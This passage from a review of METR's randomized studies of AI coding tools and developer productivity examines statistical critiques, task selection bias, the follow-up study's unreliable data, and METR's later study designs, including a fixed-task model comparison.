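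The finding that AI tools slowed developers down is therefore fragile, but the evidence against a large average speedup in this setting is much stronger. Even if the published confidence interval were twice as wide, it would reach only to a 13% time saving, which is less than the 20% the developers believed they had saved and the nearly 40% outside experts had forecast.

The size of the slowdown also depends on which developers are counted. Three developers left unfinished some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and excluding them raises the slowdown from 19% to 42%. Excluding everyone with an unfinished task in either condition gives a slowdown of 21%.

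Confidence intervals do not account for possible bias in how METR recruited its developers. Becker and colleagues themselves noted that people who rely heavily on AI may have stayed away because they would lose it on half of their tasks. Nobody raised this concern during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not join another such study for this reason. In METR's next study, this reluctance was much more widespread.

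### Whether one task affected another

Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, criticised the trial the day after METR published it (Recht 2025). He objected to calling it a randomized controlled trial because all 16 developers received both treatments and there was no separate control group. This objection is mostly about terminology, since the tasks where AI was not allowed serve as the control group.

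Recht's better argument is that work on one task could affect how long another took. The standard analysis assumes that the time a task takes depends only on that task's own condition, meaning whether AI was allowed. But the developers chose the order of their tasks and sometimes worked on several at once. A developer might be sluggish by the fourth task of the day, or better with a new tool after the eighth. Recht thought such spillovers made a precise estimate of the speedup impossible with this design.

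If tiredness affects both kinds of task equally, it makes the times noisier but favours neither condition. It would distort the comparison if, for example, developers had done their AI-disallowed tasks while fresh. METR received no reports of this, but Becker and colleagues could not observe whole working days and listed task order among the unclear causes of the slowdown. Knowledge might also carry over between tasks. If a developer learned about a piece of code from a model, they might then be quicker at an AI-disallowed task involving nearby code, which would make AI look less useful than it was. The trial did not measure this.

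Recht also complained that METR's regression gives every developer the same speedup. Because of random assignment, the regression still estimates an average effect when individual effects differ. Converting the result back into a percentage is a larger problem, because the conversion is exact only if AI leaves the spread of the unexplained variation in task times unchanged. If AI makes extreme overruns more common, like the two that Denicola described, average time rises by more than the regression indicates, and the 19% figure would be too low.

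Recht was happy with only one summary, the plain averages and standard deviations for each condition, but those averages show a larger slowdown, of 34%. He also asked METR to release the raw data. METR published the data and code, and its progress report for that summer links to a statistical replication by an economist. Although he doubted the error bars, Recht accepted that people were far too optimistic about productivity gains from AI.

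Complaints about hourly pay and self-reported times do little to weaken the first trial's findings, because developers were paid the same rate whether or not they could use AI, and the screen recordings support the reported times.

### Tasks that never entered the trial, and tasks that left it

The comparison among the listed tasks is fair because developers listed them before the coin flips. But it doesn't measure AI's effect on tasks they didn't list, such as the daunting ones Bloom held back.

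The task lists differed from normal work in other ways. METR wanted tasks of two hours or less, and one developer described them as the usual work but "sampled from the small end". The lists also left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Becker and colleagues could not tell which way this pushed the result. Small, well-defined tasks suit both a language model and an expert working alone.

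Tasks dropped after the coin flip are more worrying because they can bias the comparison. Developers failed to finish 13 tasks and deliberately abandoned another 24, including 11 that turned out to be too hard. If most of those 11 were AI-disallowed, the remaining AI-disallowed tasks would have been easier than the AI-allowed ones, and METR would have overestimated the slowdown. Developers did finish fewer AI-disallowed tasks (110) than AI-allowed ones (136), but fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. The developers also told METR that they hadn't dropped tasks because of the ban on AI, and METR reached the same conclusion after reviewing those tasks.

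### The follow-up study

METR started a larger study in August 2025, using the latest tools. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the study's data were too unreliable to measure the current effect of AI.

The method was nearly the same, but this time there were 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The newcomers' projects were more varied and included smaller, newer and less mature ones. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR (2026) gave separate estimates for returning and new developers:

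| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither estimate establishes a speedup. The evidence of a change since the first trial is somewhat clearer, as the returning developers' estimate is about 2.3 standard errors from the original one on the logarithmic scale. However, only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, so part of the change may reflect who returned. The estimates for returning and new developers differ by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance.

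People have misread these numbers in both directions. In the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) warned about posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people, and its confidence interval includes a slowdown.

*Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), makes the opposite mistake. It says the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged". Its table lists −19% for the first trial and −18% for the returning developers, but the first figure means that tasks took 19% more time with AI, and the second that they took 18% less. METR's wording made this mistake easy, because METR reported "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown.

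The error affects the review's main conjecture, that AI brings real gains on new code but that these gains shrink or reverse on mature projects. The returning developers had been recruited for their work on large, mature projects, yet their estimated saving was bigger than the newcomers'. This difference doesn't support the conjecture, though it is too uncertain to refute it.

### Why METR distrusted the data

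METR's main reason was that the study was losing the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One developer from the first trial felt torn between helping with the research and using the tools. The lower pay probably drove some people away too. METR thought rising expectations of AI mattered more, but it cut the pay while the tools were improving, so the study can't separate the two causes.

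Developers who did join became more selective about their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they were leaving out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has one such task and ten two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. If the developer leaves out the 20-hour task, the study would find no effect, although AI would cut the total work from 40 hours to 22.

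For these reasons METR considered its estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup. The argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI would help with most. The first trial offers some support for this, since it found no slowdown on the tasks where developers expected the largest time savings. It is less clear that the people most enthusiastic about AI gain the most from it.

Other problems could have pushed the estimates either way. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when METR assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandoned the hardest tasks, the average time without AI is too low and the estimated speedup is too small. But some developers said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they used AI, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. If they were less thorough with AI, part of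 any time saved came from doing less work.

Timekeeping had also become harder, because developers often did other work while an agent ran. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slower than it is, and leaving out the effort of switching between tasks makes it look faster. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks, but they mean that the "lower bound" rests on a judgement about the main bias and is not guaranteed.

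METR still believed that AI tools were probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It based this partly on conversations with participants and called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### How much the missing work could matter

METR released the follow-up's data, and TFD, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, used them to look for differences between tasks and between developers. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), TFD estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample. Averaging METR's two published estimates, weighted by their precision, gives the same figure, with a rough interval from 16% less time to 5% more.

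If developers were withholding the tasks that suit AI best, the tasks they did submit should also show larger speedups where they expected more help. TFD found a modest difference, with a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and chose one that produced a large contrast, so even this difference may be exaggerated. The largest estimated speedup for any developer was 25%.

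TFD then estimated that the average speedup might be about 20% if half the tasks and developers were missing and the missing ones resembled the most favourable in the data. TFD described this estimate as rough and deliberately biased towards high speedups.

The assumption that half the tasks are missing is generous, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks, and METR thought that only a minority of tasks and developers were affected. But the exercise may be too cautious in assuming that the missing tasks resemble the best of those that remained. A task that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2 is far outside that range. The data can't show how common such tasks are, since developers kept them out of the study.

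### What METR has tried since

METR listed several options for continuing the research. It could give everyone the same task, or run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay so that people would accept working without AI. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would make refusals more likely and require more participants to detect an effect. The other options were better questionnaires, records of how people use AI, and tests of agents working alone.

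Usage records have the opposite selection problem to the follow-up, because they contain only work that people chose to give to an agent. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who used Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that their tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The study's author treated the estimates as a soft upper bound and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

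METR surveyed 349 technical workers about both the speed and the value of their work. These can differ because someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand, but that they would never have built without AI. The time saving is then large, but the added value may be small. Angels Den, an investment network, reported median gains in the survey of 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the perception gap in the first trial is a good reason to distrust the speed figure in particular.

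METR has also moved from studying individual tasks to studying the output of a whole company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data about models, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment comes closer to the feedback loop that METR originally wanted to detect, but its result can't be converted into a speedup for a developer on a task.

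METR's newest design gives every participant the same task. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

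This design avoids the main problems of the follow-up because developers don't have to give up AI and can't hold back the tasks that suit it best. But it measures the advantage of one model over another, so it can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. It also replaces the developers' own projects with a single assigned task, so it leaves out their deep knowledge of the code, which probably contributed to the original slowdown.
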